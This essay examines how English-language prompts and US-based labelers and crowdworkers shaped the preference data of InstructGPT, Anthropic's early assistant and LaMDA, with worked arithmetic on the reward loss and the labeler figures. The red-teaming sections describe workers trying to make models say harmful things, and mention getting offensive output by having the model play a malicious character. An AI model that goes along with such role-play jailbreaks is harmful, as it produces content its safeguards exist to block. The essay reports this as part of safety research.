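# English and American Skew in Early Preference Prompts for AI Assistants

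## How prompts shape an assistant trained on human preferences

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT starts out as a base model, a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. A base model writes fluently but does not reliably answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) compares how two models continue the text "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base model Llama 3.1 405B names George W. Bush and then continues with state governors, gambling law and calendar trivia. Tülu 3 405B, a model with assistant training, gives Bush's name and the dates of his two terms, then stops.

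Much of the training of AI assistants relies on human judgment. People compare two or more answers to the same request, and the developer trains the model to give answers more like the ones they preferred. Each such request is called a preference prompt, and the mix of topics, languages and settings across the training prompts is the prompt distribution. The prompts for the first assistants trained this way were almost all in English. They came largely from early customers of OpenAI's API (the interface through which outside users send text to its models) and US crowdworkers (people hired through online task platforms). Assistants now have users in many more countries and languages. Whether the early skew affects these users depends first on what a prompt does during training.

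### The three steps

OpenAI set the pattern with InstructGPT, built from its base model GPT-3. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes three steps, adapted from OpenAI's earlier work on summarizing Reddit posts.

The first step is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). About 40 paid contractors, called labelers, wrote example answers to about 13,000 prompts, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to reproduce those answers.

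In the second step the labelers judged answers instead of writing them. For each of about 33,000 prompts, a labeler ranked between four and nine model answers from best to worst. A ranking of four answers contains 6 pairs, and a ranking of nine contains 36. OpenAI used the pairs to train a reward model, a separate network that takes in a prompt and an answer and puts out a single number, the score. Training minimizes this loss:

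$$\text{loss}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}}\,E_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w)-r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

Here *x* is the prompt, *y<sub>w</sub>* is the answer the labeler ranked higher in a pair, and *y<sub>l</sub>* is the one ranked lower. *D* is the collection of human comparisons, and *E* is the average over it. *r<sub>θ</sub>(x, y)* is the score for answer *y* to prompt *x*, and *θ* stands for the network's adjustable parameters. The function σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−*z*</sup>) turns any number into a probability. *K* is the number of answers the labeler ranked, and the fraction in front divides by the number of pairs they form.

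The difference between two answers' scores is the predicted log odds that the labeler prefers the first answer to the second. If the scores are equal, the predicted probability is 50 percent and the loss is 0.69. If the preferred answer scores two points higher, the predicted probability of the labeler's choice is 88 percent and the loss falls to 0.13; if it scores two points lower, the loss is 2.13. The formula uses only differences between answers to the same prompt, so the loss does not directly constrain scores for kinds of requests that never occur in *D*, and the network has to extrapolate them.

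The third step, reinforcement learning, gives reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) its name. The model being trained, called the "policy", writes an answer to a prompt. The reward model scores the answer, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) makes high-scoring answers more likely. No human judges the answers at this stage. OpenAI ran 256,000 such rounds on about 31,000 distinct prompts, so each prompt came up about eight times on average.

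The score is not quite the whole reward. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, had subtracted a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, and InstructGPT kept it:

$$R(x,y) = r_\theta(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi^{\text{RL}}(y\mid x)}{\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)}$$

The two π terms are the probabilities of answer *y* under the model being trained and under the SFT model it started from, and β sets the size of the penalty for drifting from the SFT model. InstructGPT used β = 0.02, so an answer that training has made 100 times as probable loses about 0.09 points. Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It discourages the model from collapsing onto one narrow type of answer, and it keeps answers similar to those the reward model was trained on, where its scores are somewhat reliable. Training for the final InstructGPT models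 also included ordinary next-word prediction on GPT-3's original training data, because RLHF alone had lowered results on several standard language tests.

RLHF is now one part of a longer process that, in Lambert's account, also includes supervised fine-tuning and a newer kind of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics. Some developers skip the reward model and train directly on the stored comparisons, most often with direct preference optimization (DPO). The term "preference tuning" covers training both with and without a reward model.

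### Prompts enter twice

After the first step, which trains on example answers, prompts affect training at two points. They determine which comparisons train the reward model and which requests the policy answers during reinforcement learning. OpenAI used a separate prompt set for each. Under DPO, a single set serves both purposes because the policy trains directly on the comparisons.

The two roles can be separated, as an experiment in *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) shows fairly clearly. They trained a 13-billion-parameter model with PPO and varied the reward model and the policy's prompts separately. With a large reward model and policy prompts taken from the training set of a grade-school math test, the model's score on that test rose from 46 to 62 percent. With a smaller reward model trained on the same general-purpose comparisons, the result was the opposite,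 and math prompts did worse than the general prompts that the reward model had trained on. Ivison and colleagues suspect that the smaller reward model generalized poorly to unfamiliar prompts.

The experiment varied subject matter, not language, so applying its result to language is an analogy, though a natural one. Adding Swahili prompts to the third step should help only if the reward model can distinguish good Swahili answers from bad ones. This worry has older theoretical support. According to *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), machine learning models typically make meaningful predictions only on inputs like their training data, and this problem is more severe for the reward model than for the policy.

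Adding prompts does not always improve a model. In *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), enlarging the prompt set brought no improvement. The model's answers to about 90 percent of the new prompts already scored above the reference answers, which left little to learn from them. How well the training prompts match those in use seems to matter more than their number. In *Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (2025), a model trained on prompts from the same source as the test prompts beat one trained on synthetic prompts. Matching has limits too, since the average over 11 benchmarks did not rise when Ivison and colleagues mixed extra math and code prompts into an already diverse set. They rank the quality of the preference data first among the four ingredients they tested, and policy prompts last. If that order holds across languages,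 a gap in the comparisons is more serious than a gap in the policy prompts.

Prompts also cannot teach a model responses it never produces, because in reinforcement learning the model learns from its own attempts. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) rewarded models only for producing one exact film quotation. A model with an initial chance of roughly 3.5 percent of producing it learned the task after about 40 steps without progress. A smaller model with a chance of about 0.5 percent never learned it. Rewarding partial progress can get around this barrier, and reward models give graded scores, so RLHF may not have the same hard cutoff. Still, if a base model rarely writes good paragraphs in some language, RLHF has few of them to reinforce.

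### What a 99 percent share does

Training lowers an average loss, and an average gives each group weight in proportion to its size. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, work out the consequences for minority groups in general. With English prompts as one group and all other languages as the second, and *p* as the English share:

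$$L_{\text{total}} = p\,L_{\text{English}} + (1-p)\,L_{\text{rest}}$$

Suppose *p* = 0.99, about what Ouyang and colleagues suspect for InstructGPT. Cutting the English loss by 0.01 then lowers the total loss by 0.0099. The loss on the other languages would have to fall by 0.99 to lower the total by the same amount.

A reward model that guesses blindly has a loss of 0.69 per pair. If 1% of the pairs are in languages other than English, going from guessing to perfect predictions on all of them would lower the average loss by only 0.0069. Lowering the loss on English pairs by 0.01 would reduce the average more.

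This arithmetic describes only the incentive in training. The outcome also depends on the parameters that the languages share, because an adjustment made for English also changes the scores of Spanish answers, for better or worse. If the network represents a clear, accurate answer in much the same way in any language, English comparisons improve the Spanish scores without additional Spanish comparisons. This is called cross-lingual transfer.

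*A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (LeVine, Pikus and colleagues, 2023) tested how often a reward model trained on English gave the higher score to the summary that people had preferred. It did so 72.3 percent of the time on English text, and 64.4 percent on average after the posts and summaries were machine-translated into French, Spanish or German. Guessing would give 50 percent, so the model kept nearly two thirds of its advantage over chance. Translating the summaries lowered accuracy more than translating the posts. LeVine and colleagues conjecture that pretraining on many languages had already given the model a shared internal representation of them. Translation errors may explain part of the drop, but all three languages are European ones with plenty of text, so the result is probably a favorable case. It doesn't show whether finished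 assistants benefit in the same way.

Shared parameters help when the groups want the same thing, but when they want different things, the model tends to favor the larger group. Hashimoto and colleagues show this with a model that can output only one number, where one group's data sit at 1 and the other's at −1. If the first group supplies 99 percent of the data, minimizing squared error gives 0.98. Minimizing absolute error gives exactly 1, so the smaller group has no influence. A language model is more flexible, since its answer can depend on the language and content of the request. But it needs examples to learn the distinction, and a skewed prompt distribution lacks them.

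The skew can also reinforce itself. Hashimoto and colleagues simulated a system that retrains on data from its own users, who leave when it serves them badly. Two groups began with equal numbers and similar accuracy, but after 500 rounds almost no data came from one of them. The same could have happened with InstructGPT, because most of its prompts came from people trying out an earlier version of the model. People who got poor answers in Turkish had little reason to keep sending Turkish prompts. Nobody appears to have measured whether this happened.

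### Language, setting and judges

The phrase "English and American" combines properties that can vary independently. One is the language of the prompts. Language skew means that one language's share of the training prompts is far higher than its share among the model's users.

Prompts also differ in the setting they assume. The sample prompts that Ouyang and colleagues print include a question about who was president of the United States in 1955. Translated into Spanish, it would still be about American history. A student in Lagos may ask in English how to register for a Nigerian university entrance exam, and that prompt has no American setting even though it is in English.

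The labelers' backgrounds also affect which answers are preferred. If labelers in Ohio rank the answers to that student's question, they may well prefer a fluent answer with the wrong procedure to a clumsy one with the right procedure. Cultural skew can enter both the prompts and the judgments when the people writing or ranking take one country's institutions, habits or opinions for granted. The InstructGPT labelers came mostly from the United States and Southeast Asia, so they were a more international group than the language of the prompts would suggest. They also worked to OpenAI's rules. In its guidelines for the final evaluations, the company reminded them that "the president" need not mean the American president. Ouyang and colleagues write that they also aligned the model to their own preferences as researchers.

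The distinction matters in practice because fixing one skew can leave the others in place. Translating American prompts into forty languages, for example, changes only their language. Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025), in *Multilingual != Multicultural*, found a similar separation between language and opinion in finished models. They compared model output in English, Danish, Dutch and Portuguese with World Values Survey responses from the relevant countries. Google's Gemma models that were better at a language also matched its speakers' opinions more closely, but OpenAI's models showed no such pattern outside English.

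Languages also differ in how much text is available for pretraining, which is separate from how many preference prompts they have. High-resource languages have a great deal of this text, while low-resource languages such as Yoruba and Javanese have little. *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages* (2024), a review of 150 papers, found limited agreement on what qualifies as low-resource. *NaijaNLP* (2025), a survey of work on Nigerian languages, counts more than 90 percent of the world's 7,170 languages as low-resource. *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion* (Joshi, Santy and colleagues, 2020) found that language technology represents only a very small number of the world's languages. German is high-resource but made up a very small share of the InstructGPT prompts. Yoruba is short of both pretraining text and preference prompts, so when an assistant answers badly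 in Yoruba, the preference prompts are only one possible cause.

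## The InstructGPT prompts and the people who judged them

The prompts used to train InstructGPT came from the contractors OpenAI paid to label data and from customers trying out its models. Labelers wrote most of the prompts for supervised fine-tuning, and customers supplied most of those for the later training stages. OpenAI published some figures on the labelers' nationalities and almost none on the customers'.

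### From labelers to customers

OpenAI opened its API in June 2020 as a limited beta with a waiting list, according to AIwire's *OpenAI GPT-3 Waiting List Dropped as GPT-3 Is Fully Released* (2021). The API offered GPT-3, a base model, so users seldom typed plain instructions. Instead, they wrote text for it to continue, such as a numbered list of baby names that stops at number three. OpenAI first needed people to write instructions before it could train a model to follow them.

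OpenAI asked its labelers to write prompts. For some, they could make up any task, as long as the tasks varied. Others combined an instruction with several worked examples, such as an instruction to judge the mood of tweets followed by tweets marked positive or negative. The labelers also wrote prompts based on the uses people had described when they applied for the API. According to Ouyang and colleagues, a separate labeler first turned these applications into vague, general tasks to keep the applicants anonymous. So the interests of people on the waiting list shaped the training data before any of them had sent a prompt to InstructGPT.

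OpenAI trained a first InstructGPT model on labelers' answers to these prompts and put it on the API in January 2021, the date given in its *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022). OpenAI could then collect the instructions customers typed into the Playground, a web page for trying out models directly. Whenever someone switched to an InstructGPT model there, a notice warned that OpenAI might train future models on the prompts.

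OpenAI took no data from applications in production, because consent was easier to get in the Playground. This probably narrowed the data. More than 300 applications were using GPT-3 by March 2021, according to OpenAI's *GPT-3 powers the next generation of apps* (2021), and their users may not have been much like the developers who built them. Customers' Spanish messages to a Mexican shop's GPT-3 chatbot, for example, would have entered the training data only if a developer pasted them into the Playground.

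OpenAI then removed prompts that shared a long opening with another prompt, filtered out those with personal information, and kept at most about 200 per organization. Ouyang and colleagues give these counts for the three training sets:

| Training set | Prompts from labelers | Prompts from customers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 11,295 | 1,430 | 12,725 |
| Reward model | 6,623 | 26,584 | 33,207 |
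| Reinforcement learning | 0 | 31,144 | 31,144 |

Labelers wrote 89 percent of the supervised fine-tuning prompts. Customers sent 80 percent of the reward model's prompts and all of the reinforcement learning prompts. The labelers' 11,295 prompts contain fewer than 11,295 distinct tasks, because OpenAI built several prompts from one instruction by pairing it with different worked examples.

The paper does not report the number of customers, but it can be estimated from the averages. Each customer contributed an average of 5.35 prompts to the reward model's training set and 6.01 to the reinforcement learning set. Dividing the customer prompts by these averages gives about 5,000 customers for each set, perhaps largely the same ones. Few customers can have come near the cap of 200 prompts, given such low averages. The cap did ensure that no organization supplied as much as 1 percent of either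 set. It did not restrict where the organizations were, so it would have allowed all 5,000 customers to be in California.

### Which countries the API served

For most of the project, people could use the API only if OpenAI admitted them from the waiting list. The list started with OpenAI employees, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that this biased the eventual users toward the company's networks. They give no breakdown of users by country.

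In March 2021 OpenAI said it had tens of thousands of developers on the platform, the majority of them across North America, Europe, Asia and Australia. Those regions hold about three quarters of the world's population, so the description fits both a mostly American customer base and an evenly spread one. It does suggest that a minority of the developers were in Africa and South America.

OpenAI (2021) ended its waiting list on November 18, 2021, and opened the API to developers in "supported countries". The news site Silicon Republic reported the next day that Ireland was one of them. AIwire reported that Cuba, Iran and Russia were not, and quoted an analyst, James Kobielus, as saying that OpenAI had not explained how it chose the countries. Peru was still not supported four months later, when Abel1011 (2022) used the OpenAI developer forum thread *Why GPT-3 api login is blocked in my country?*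 to ask the company to include it soon.

These fragments are better evidence about the API at the end of 2021 than about the training prompts. OpenAI announced the InstructGPT results ten weeks after it dropped the waiting list, so most of the prompts probably date from when it still picked its users. A country missing from the November list may also have had a few users during the beta.

Access was probably only one reason for the lack of other languages. Peter Welinder, OpenAI's vice president of product and partnerships, told AIwire in November 2021 that GPT-3 was so far primarily for English, though it could also translate well, for example into French. A developer planning a product in Thai had less reason to apply, and one who got access may well have tested the model in English.

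### How much of the data was English

Ouyang and colleagues checked the languages of about 110,000 items with langid.py, a program that guesses what language a text is in. It classed about 96 percent as English. The researchers estimated that the true share might be 99 percent or higher, because the program makes mistakes. The 110,000 figure seems to cover both the training sets and the validation sets (prompts OpenAI set aside to check its models during development), which together come to 112,801.

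A correction from 96 to 99 percent may look like a small one, but it implies that most of the items flagged as foreign were really English. Let *p* be the true English share, *f* the fraction of English items that the program takes for another language, and *m* the fraction of foreign items that it takes for English. Then

$$\text{reported English share} = p(1-f) + (1-p)\,m$$

Suppose *p* is 0.99, *f* is 0.03 and *m* is zero. The reported share is then 0.99 × 0.97, or 96 percent. Of 110,000 items, 108,900 would be English and 1,100 non-English. The program would flag all 1,100 non-English items and 3,267 English ones, so about three quarters of the 4,367 flagged items would be English. When a group makes up only 1 percent of the data, even a fairly accurate program can wrongly assign more items to the group than actually belong to it.

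The 3 percent error rate is an assumption chosen to fit the figures, but a plausible one. Programs of this kind have trouble with short texts, and a quarter of the reward model's training prompts were 20 tokens or shorter (a token is a word or part of one). Some were only one token long. Others would have contained computer code or lists of product names, which don't clearly belong to any one language.

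The reported 96 percent could also be the true share, if the program made no mistakes. Someone could have checked by reading a hundred of the items it flagged as non-English. About 75 of them would be English if the true share was 99 percent, and hardly any if the program was accurate. Ouyang and colleagues describe no such check, so their 99 percent is best treated as an informed guess.

Whether 1 percent or 4 percent of the prompts were in other languages makes little difference to the amount of English, but a fourfold difference to everything else. One percent of the reward model's 33,207 training prompts is about 330, and 4 percent is about 1,330, assuming that this set had the same mix as the whole. Ouyang and colleagues write that the non-English prompts covered at least 20 languages and then name 36, from Spanish and French to Swahili, Malayalam and Tibetan. An even split over 36 languages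 would give each one about 9 prompts at the low estimate and 37 at the high one. The real split was surely uneven, so many of the languages would have had fewer. Some may be on the list only because the program misread an English prompt. Hindi and Bengali, two of the most widely spoken languages in the world, are not on the list.

### American settings in the sample prompts

The language check can't show whether the prompts assumed American surroundings. OpenAI did not print its customers' prompts. The paper instead includes invented samples, which Ouyang and colleagues call "fictional but realistic".

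About three dozen of the samples imitate requests to InstructGPT. The question about the president in 1955 comes right after one about life expectancy in the United States. Another sample involves a Broadway play, and a third is a question about who built the Statue of Liberty. A request to summarize a text "for a second-grade student" is less distinctly American. The only sample that names another present-day country is a question about the indigenous people of New Zealand. But most of the samples have no national setting, such as the requests for the derivative of the sine function or a story about a bear who goes to the beach.

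A separate list of prompts, modeled on those sent to the original GPT-3, is more American. One is for rewriting sentences such as "She no go to sleep" in "Standard American English". Others mention the capital of California, George Lucas and the next Star Wars movie. OpenAI used prompts of this kind to evaluate its models and did not train InstructGPT on them, so they are weaker evidence about the training data. But they suggest what the researchers considered ordinary use of the API.

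In both lists, a researcher who invents a realistic prompt about Broadway may have seen many like it, or may simply have thought of Broadway. The lists therefore can't be used to estimate how common such prompts were, and the paper has no count of cultural content. Labelers tagged many of the real prompts for other properties. They marked 7.7 percent of the reward model's training prompts as requests for opinionated content and 1.1 percent as requests for a moral judgment. None of the published tags records a country. The closest is "identity dependent", which labelers applied to 0.9 percent of the supervised fine-tuning prompts and which the paper does not define.

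Counting American prompts would miss part of the problem, because a prompt with nothing American in it can still get an American answer. Labelers sorted the reward model's prompts by use, and 46 percent were requests to generate text, such as stories, advertisements and emails. Another 11 percent were requests for ideas. A request for a short story about a wedding usually doesn't specify where the wedding takes place or what the guests eat, so the model chooses. It may choose American details, and the reward model learns from the labelers whether the result is a good answer.

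### Who the labelers were

OpenAI hired its roughly 40 labelers through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and Scale AI, a data-labeling company. It sent them a voluntary, anonymous survey, and 19 replied. Of those who gave a nationality, 22 percent were Filipino, 22 percent Bangladeshi and 17 percent American. The percentages fit 18 answers better than 19, which would mean four Filipinos, four Bangladeshis, three Americans, and one person each from Albania, Brazil, Canada, Colombia, India, Uruguay and Zimbabwe.

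Fewer than one in five of the respondents were American, and most came from countries where English is not the majority's first language. But the survey is weak evidence about the whole team. If 18 of 40 labelers gave a nationality, the team could have included from 3 to 25 Americans. The figures also count people rather than judgments, and one full-time labeler may have ranked more answers than several others combined. Ouyang and colleagues report that most of the team lived in the United States or Southeast Asia, but this doesn't quite match the survey, which asked about nationality, and Bangladesh is usually counted as part of South Asia.

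The respondents were also not typical of their own countries. Fourteen of the 19 were under 35, and 17 had a university degree. A young graduate in Dhaka who does freelance work in English for an American company probably does not have the same preferences as most Bangladeshis, even if they know a great deal about Bangladesh.

### Rules and screening

Before hiring labelers, OpenAI also tested whether their judgments matched those of its researchers. The researchers marked which prompts and answers in a set were sensitive, meaning likely to arouse strong negative feelings, and measured how often each candidate agreed with them. They did the same with rankings of model answers to API prompts. Candidates also wrote answers to a few delicate requests, which the researchers graded from 1 to 7. The rough cutoffs were 75 percent agreement and a grade of 6.

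Finally, OpenAI asked the candidates which topics or cultural groups they felt comfortable identifying sensitive speech for. It could not legally hire by demographic group, so it used this question to assemble a team that covered a broad range of topics and groups. The question may have helped, and the mix of nationalities at least suggests that the screening didn't exclude people from other countries. But the rest of the process favored candidates whose judgment matched the researchers'. A candidate who found a joke about a religious leader offensive by the standards of Manila would have lost points if the researchers had marked it harmless. Ouyang and colleagues don't report how many candidates failed or where those candidates came from.

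The labelers worked from written instructions and asked the researchers about difficult cases in a shared chat room. The researchers asked them to rank helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness when producing the training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations.

The published instructions come from those final evaluations. They list sensitivity to "internationality" as part of being helpful, and besides the example of the president they mention that "football" shouldn't mean American football, so OpenAI had clearly noticed the problem. It is uncertain whether the labelers had this guidance when they ranked the training answers, since the instructions changed during the project. The guidance could also do little about prompts missing from the dataset. The instructions had an American slant too, because their examples of false and misleading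 claims are both about Hillary Clinton going to prison. For borderline cases, labelers were to pick the answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant, which left room for their own expectations of politeness and good service.

### Prompts the labelers could not read

OpenAI generally told labelers to skip items they lacked the expertise to judge. According to Ouyang and colleagues, labelers sometimes ran simple instructions in foreign languages through a translation service instead of skipping them.

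A skipped prompt yields no comparison, so the reward model's training data may have contained even less text in other languages than customers sent in. A Turkish prompt that a labeler would have skipped could still stay in the reinforcement learning set, where a reward model trained on few or no Turkish comparisons would score the responses.

Translation lets a labeler compare answers in a language they can't read, but it hides some of what they should judge. They can see whether a translated answer is on topic and perhaps whether it is correct. But the translation service may turn clumsy grammar, the wrong form of address or a phrase nobody would use into smooth English, and it can also translate a good answer badly. A reward model trained on these comparisons would learn something about content and very little about style.

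The labelers' own languages were probably of limited use here. Ouyang and colleagues don't report which languages they spoke, but Filipinos and Bangladeshis were the largest groups in the survey, and neither Tagalog nor Bengali is among the prompts' 36 languages. German and Japanese are, although none of the respondents was German or Japanese. The Latin American labelers could presumably have judged prompts in Spanish and Portuguese.

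### What the held-out labelers tested

OpenAI tested whether its model suited only the people who had trained it. It hired a separate group of "held-out" labelers, who produced no training data, and they preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the training labelers. Ouyang and colleagues also divided the training labelers into five groups and trained reward models on the judgments of four groups at a time. The models correctly predicted the choices of labelers whose judgments they were trained on 72.4 percent of the time, and those of the group left out 69.6 percent of the time.

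A loss of less than three points is good evidence that the reward model had not just learned the quirks of particular labelers. It is much weaker evidence that the model could predict the preferences of people from other cultures. The held-out labelers came from the same two vendors, and so presumably from a similar pool of English-speaking freelancers. They had not gone through the screening, which makes the test somewhat more demanding, but they judged prompts from the same customers. If each of the five groups included Filipinos, Bangladeshis and Americans, a reward model would already have trained on the judgments of people much like those in the group left out.

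It was also an easy question to agree on, because GPT-3 often failed to do what the prompt asked. A Nigerian and a Norwegian could both prefer InstructGPT for that reason and still disagree about which of two competent answers gives better advice on caring for an elderly parent. A proper test would be to train a reward model on comparisons from one country and measure how well it predicts choices in another, on prompts where the two are likely to differ. Ouyang and colleagues call for more work on broader groups of users and on questions where people disagree.

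To save money, the InstructGPT team had only one labeler judge most of the comparisons. When two training labelers judged the same pair, they agreed 73 percent of the time, and the held-out labelers agreed with one another 77 percent of the time. Some of the disagreement must be carelessness or chance, and some may reflect the labelers' nationalities, but there is usually no way to separate these causes with a single judgment per comparison.

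The prompts for the main evaluation had a similar limitation. OpenAI tested InstructGPT on prompts from customers who were not in the training data, and labelers preferred it to GPT-3 85 percent of the time. But both groups of customers used the same API. If hardly any of the test customers wrote in Indonesian, the 85 percent figure would be about the same whether InstructGPT handled Indonesian well or badly.

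In January 2022 OpenAI made InstructGPT the default on its API, in updated versions trained on the same human feedback. OpenAI wrote in the announcement that the model was biased toward the cultural values of English-speaking people because it was trained to follow instructions in English. This bias is plausible, but training in English does not guarantee it. Filipino and Bangladeshi labelers may have ranked some answers in ways that moved the model away from American preferences, or the screening and rules may have left them little room to do so. Finding out which happened would require examining the model's answers.

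## Crowdworkers and English data behind other early assistants

OpenAI could collect prompts from thousands of customers. Anthropic and Google gathered data for their first assistants before releasing any, so they recruited people to write the prompts. These people lived in the United States and worked in English. At Anthropic, a few dozen of them supplied most of both the requests and the judgments.

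### Workers who wrote and judged

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how the AI company Anthropic collected its data through a chat window. A worker typed a request, received two answers and chose the better one, and the conversation continued from there. Each choice became a comparison for training the reward model, and a typical conversation produced about four. In a second version of the task, used for red teaming (deliberately trying to make a model misbehave), workers chose the more harmful answer.

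The project produced about 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 from red teaming. At four per conversation, that is roughly 40,000 conversations.

These workers wrote the prompts themselves, so unlike some InstructGPT labelers, they never had to judge one they couldn't read. But the prompts covered only what the workers thought to ask, so Anthropic had a Turkish prompt, for example, only if one of them wrote it.

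A worker's first choice also affected later prompts. If someone asked for a wedding story and picked the version set in a Texas church, the next three comparisons would probably be about that church too.

### A small group in the United States

Anthropic began with workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and invited only U.S. residents who held the site's "Masters" qualification. About 20 of them produced roughly 80 percent of the early data. Anthropic read their conversations and kept working with those who wrote sophisticated and varied ones.

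The resulting "select" group had around 30 members, about half from Mechanical Turk and half from Upwork, and Anthropic regularly sent them its high-priority tasks. The Mechanical Turk workers took on more work and were paid per task instead of per hour, which rewarded speed. These roughly 15 people usually made 80 to 85 percent of the group's comparisons in a given week, an average of over 5 percent each. OpenAI's cap, by contrast, had kept every customer below 1 percent of its prompts.

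Anthropic did try a wider pool. In a footnote, Bai and colleagues report considerably lower data quality from "the general and international MTurk worker population". They had made only spot checks, and the remark covers Americans without the Masters qualification as well as people abroad. They mainly checked how well people wrote, expecting good writers to be good judges of answers. A worker in Manila who knew which answer was right but wrote plain English could have done badly on such a check. Anthropic therefore had a practical reason to restrict the work to the United States, but its evidence shows little about how well people elsewhere would have judged answers.

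### Their own idea of helpful

OpenAI had screened its labelers for agreement with its researchers. Anthropic mostly let workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, and hoped that varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would make up for the lack of checking. On about 320 test comparisons, its researchers agreed with the workers only about 63 percent of the time. The workers clearly weren't just reproducing the company's opinions, so their backgrounds matter more. A crowd's errors cancel out when they are independent, but people from one country are likely to make some of the same errors.

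Anthropic told workers that lying isn't helpful, that the assistant should be polite and friendly, and that it should refuse to help with anything clearly bad or illegal. Some of the examples in its guidance had American settings, such as a question about the price of flights from Dallas to Atlanta and a request to rewrite a Reddit post in the style of the *New York Times*.

Anthropic did not expect workers to check many facts, and the workers often preferred answers containing web addresses that didn't work. The reward model had a similar weakness. In one test, on a question about how US presidential elections work, it strongly preferred a polished reply that gave the wrong number of electors over an admission of not knowing. Bai and colleagues suggest that the model made this error because a person had written the example, while all the training answers came from models. Even so, a reward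 model that misses a mistake about the Electoral College is unlikely to catch one about registering for a Nigerian university entrance exam.

### What the survey recorded

Anthropic sent an anonymous survey to the select workers and to a larger pool of Mechanical Turk workers, who mostly did red teaming. Bai and colleagues report these results:

| | Larger pool (115 replies) | Select workers (28 replies) |
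|---|---|---|
| White | 82% | 68% |
| Black or African American | 9% | 4% |
| Asian | 3% | 11% |
| Hispanic, Latino or Spanish | 1% | 4% |
| College degree or higher | 64% | 71% |
| Under 35 | 25% | 46% |

Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) compare the workers with the US population in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*. They report that 79 percent of the workers were white, compared with 75.8 percent in census estimates, and that 66 percent had a degree, compared with 32.9 percent. Both figures for the workers match the totals when the table's two columns are combined.

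By these figures, the workers were only slightly more likely to be white than the country's population, but twice as likely to have a degree. Only one of the 115 respondents answered "Hispanic", compared with about one in five people in the country. However, each person gave only one answer, so some Hispanic workers may have chosen "White".

The survey used US census categories, and the published results don't include native language or country of birth. OpenAI, by contrast, asked its labelers for their nationality. A worker who grew up in Lagos and moved to Houston would appear in Anthropic's results only as Black or African American. The workers may therefore have known more about the rest of the world than the results show, but probably not much more, since few respondents were Hispanic or Asian.

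### Which harms the attackers tried

Ganguli and colleagues collected 38,961 attacks between November 2021 and June 2022 from a red team of 324 people, all in the United States. Of these people, 307 came from Mechanical Turk and 17 from Upwork. About 50 people made roughly 80 percent of the attacks, or some 620 each, while the others averaged fewer than 30.

Anthropic told the workers to make the assistant say "obnoxious, offensive, and harmful things" and let them decide how. The workers saw two answers at each turn and picked the more harmful one. Anthropic then trained the reward model to give that answer the lower score.

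A harm therefore entered the comparisons only if a worker thought of it, wrote a prompt that might produce it, and recognized it in the answer. A worker in Ohio may never have heard the rumors that set off violence before an election in Kenya, and so would not ask the model to spread them. If the model produced such a rumor anyway, the worker might mistake it for ordinary news and mark the other answer as worse. The reward model would then have to score such rumors by extrapolating from attacks on American targets.

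The attackers also missed harms that require no foreign knowledge. Anthropic had trained its models partly on Python code, yet Ganguli and colleagues found no attack that asked for malicious code. Anthropic's staff got the model to produce offensive text by asking it to play a malicious character, but the released data contain no successful attacks of this type. If the attackers missed these two harms in 39,000 attempts, they probably also missed many that depend on knowing another country's politics, religions or slang.

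Pay may have further narrowed the range of prompts. Workers on Mechanical Turk earned between $7.50 and $9.50 for five conversations, and some reused a template that asked for an insulting term starting with a given letter, for one group after another.

Reviewers tagged a sample of 1,000 attacks by topic, and the two most common were discrimination and hate speech. The prevalence of these topics may limit the harm from the American skew, because a model that learns not to insult the groups Americans thought of may also learn not to insult others. No tag records a country, so there is no count of attacks with foreign settings.

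American assumptions also affected how Anthropic cleaned the data. Before publishing the attacks, it used a program to remove conversations that might contain personal information. The program searched for patterns such as a US state abbreviation followed by a five-digit ZIP code, or a number in the format of a US social security number. A home address in Manila would pass this filter unless something else in the conversation triggered it. That hardly mattered for data from workers in the United States, but the filter would miss many addresses if a developer reused it on Filipino conversations.

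### Google, DeepMind and Meta

Google's early assistant LaMDA had a similar pool of workers. Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022) report in *LaMDA* that all the fine-tuning and evaluation data were in English. The crowdworkers and Google employees who wrote conversations for the safety data all lived in the United States and were instructed to write in English. A separate group of 116 US crowdworkers judged the answers. In another task, which involved checking facts, raters could mark a conversation as not understandable if it was not in English.

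Instead of using RLHF, Google trained LaMDA to predict the raters' labels, and LaMDA used these predictions to discard unsafe answers and rank the rest. Google also gave its safety raters much more definite rules than Anthropic did. The rules prohibit content that unjustly affects people because of characteristics such as race, religion and caste. The mention of caste shows that Thoppilan and colleagues were thinking beyond the United States, although they acknowledge that they developed the rules for American society.

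A rule works only if raters notice when an answer breaks it. Three workers judged each answer, and an answer counted as safe if, for every rule, at least two of them found no violation. Suppose one US worker in ten would recognize a certain phrase as a caste insult, and the others would see nothing wrong. The chance that at least two of the three recognize it is

$$3(0.1)^2(0.9) + (0.1)^3 = 0.028$$

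About 97 percent of the answers with that phrase would then enter the training data labeled safe, compared with 90 percent if a single rater judged each answer. Majority voting removes careless mistakes, but also most of what only a minority of raters know.

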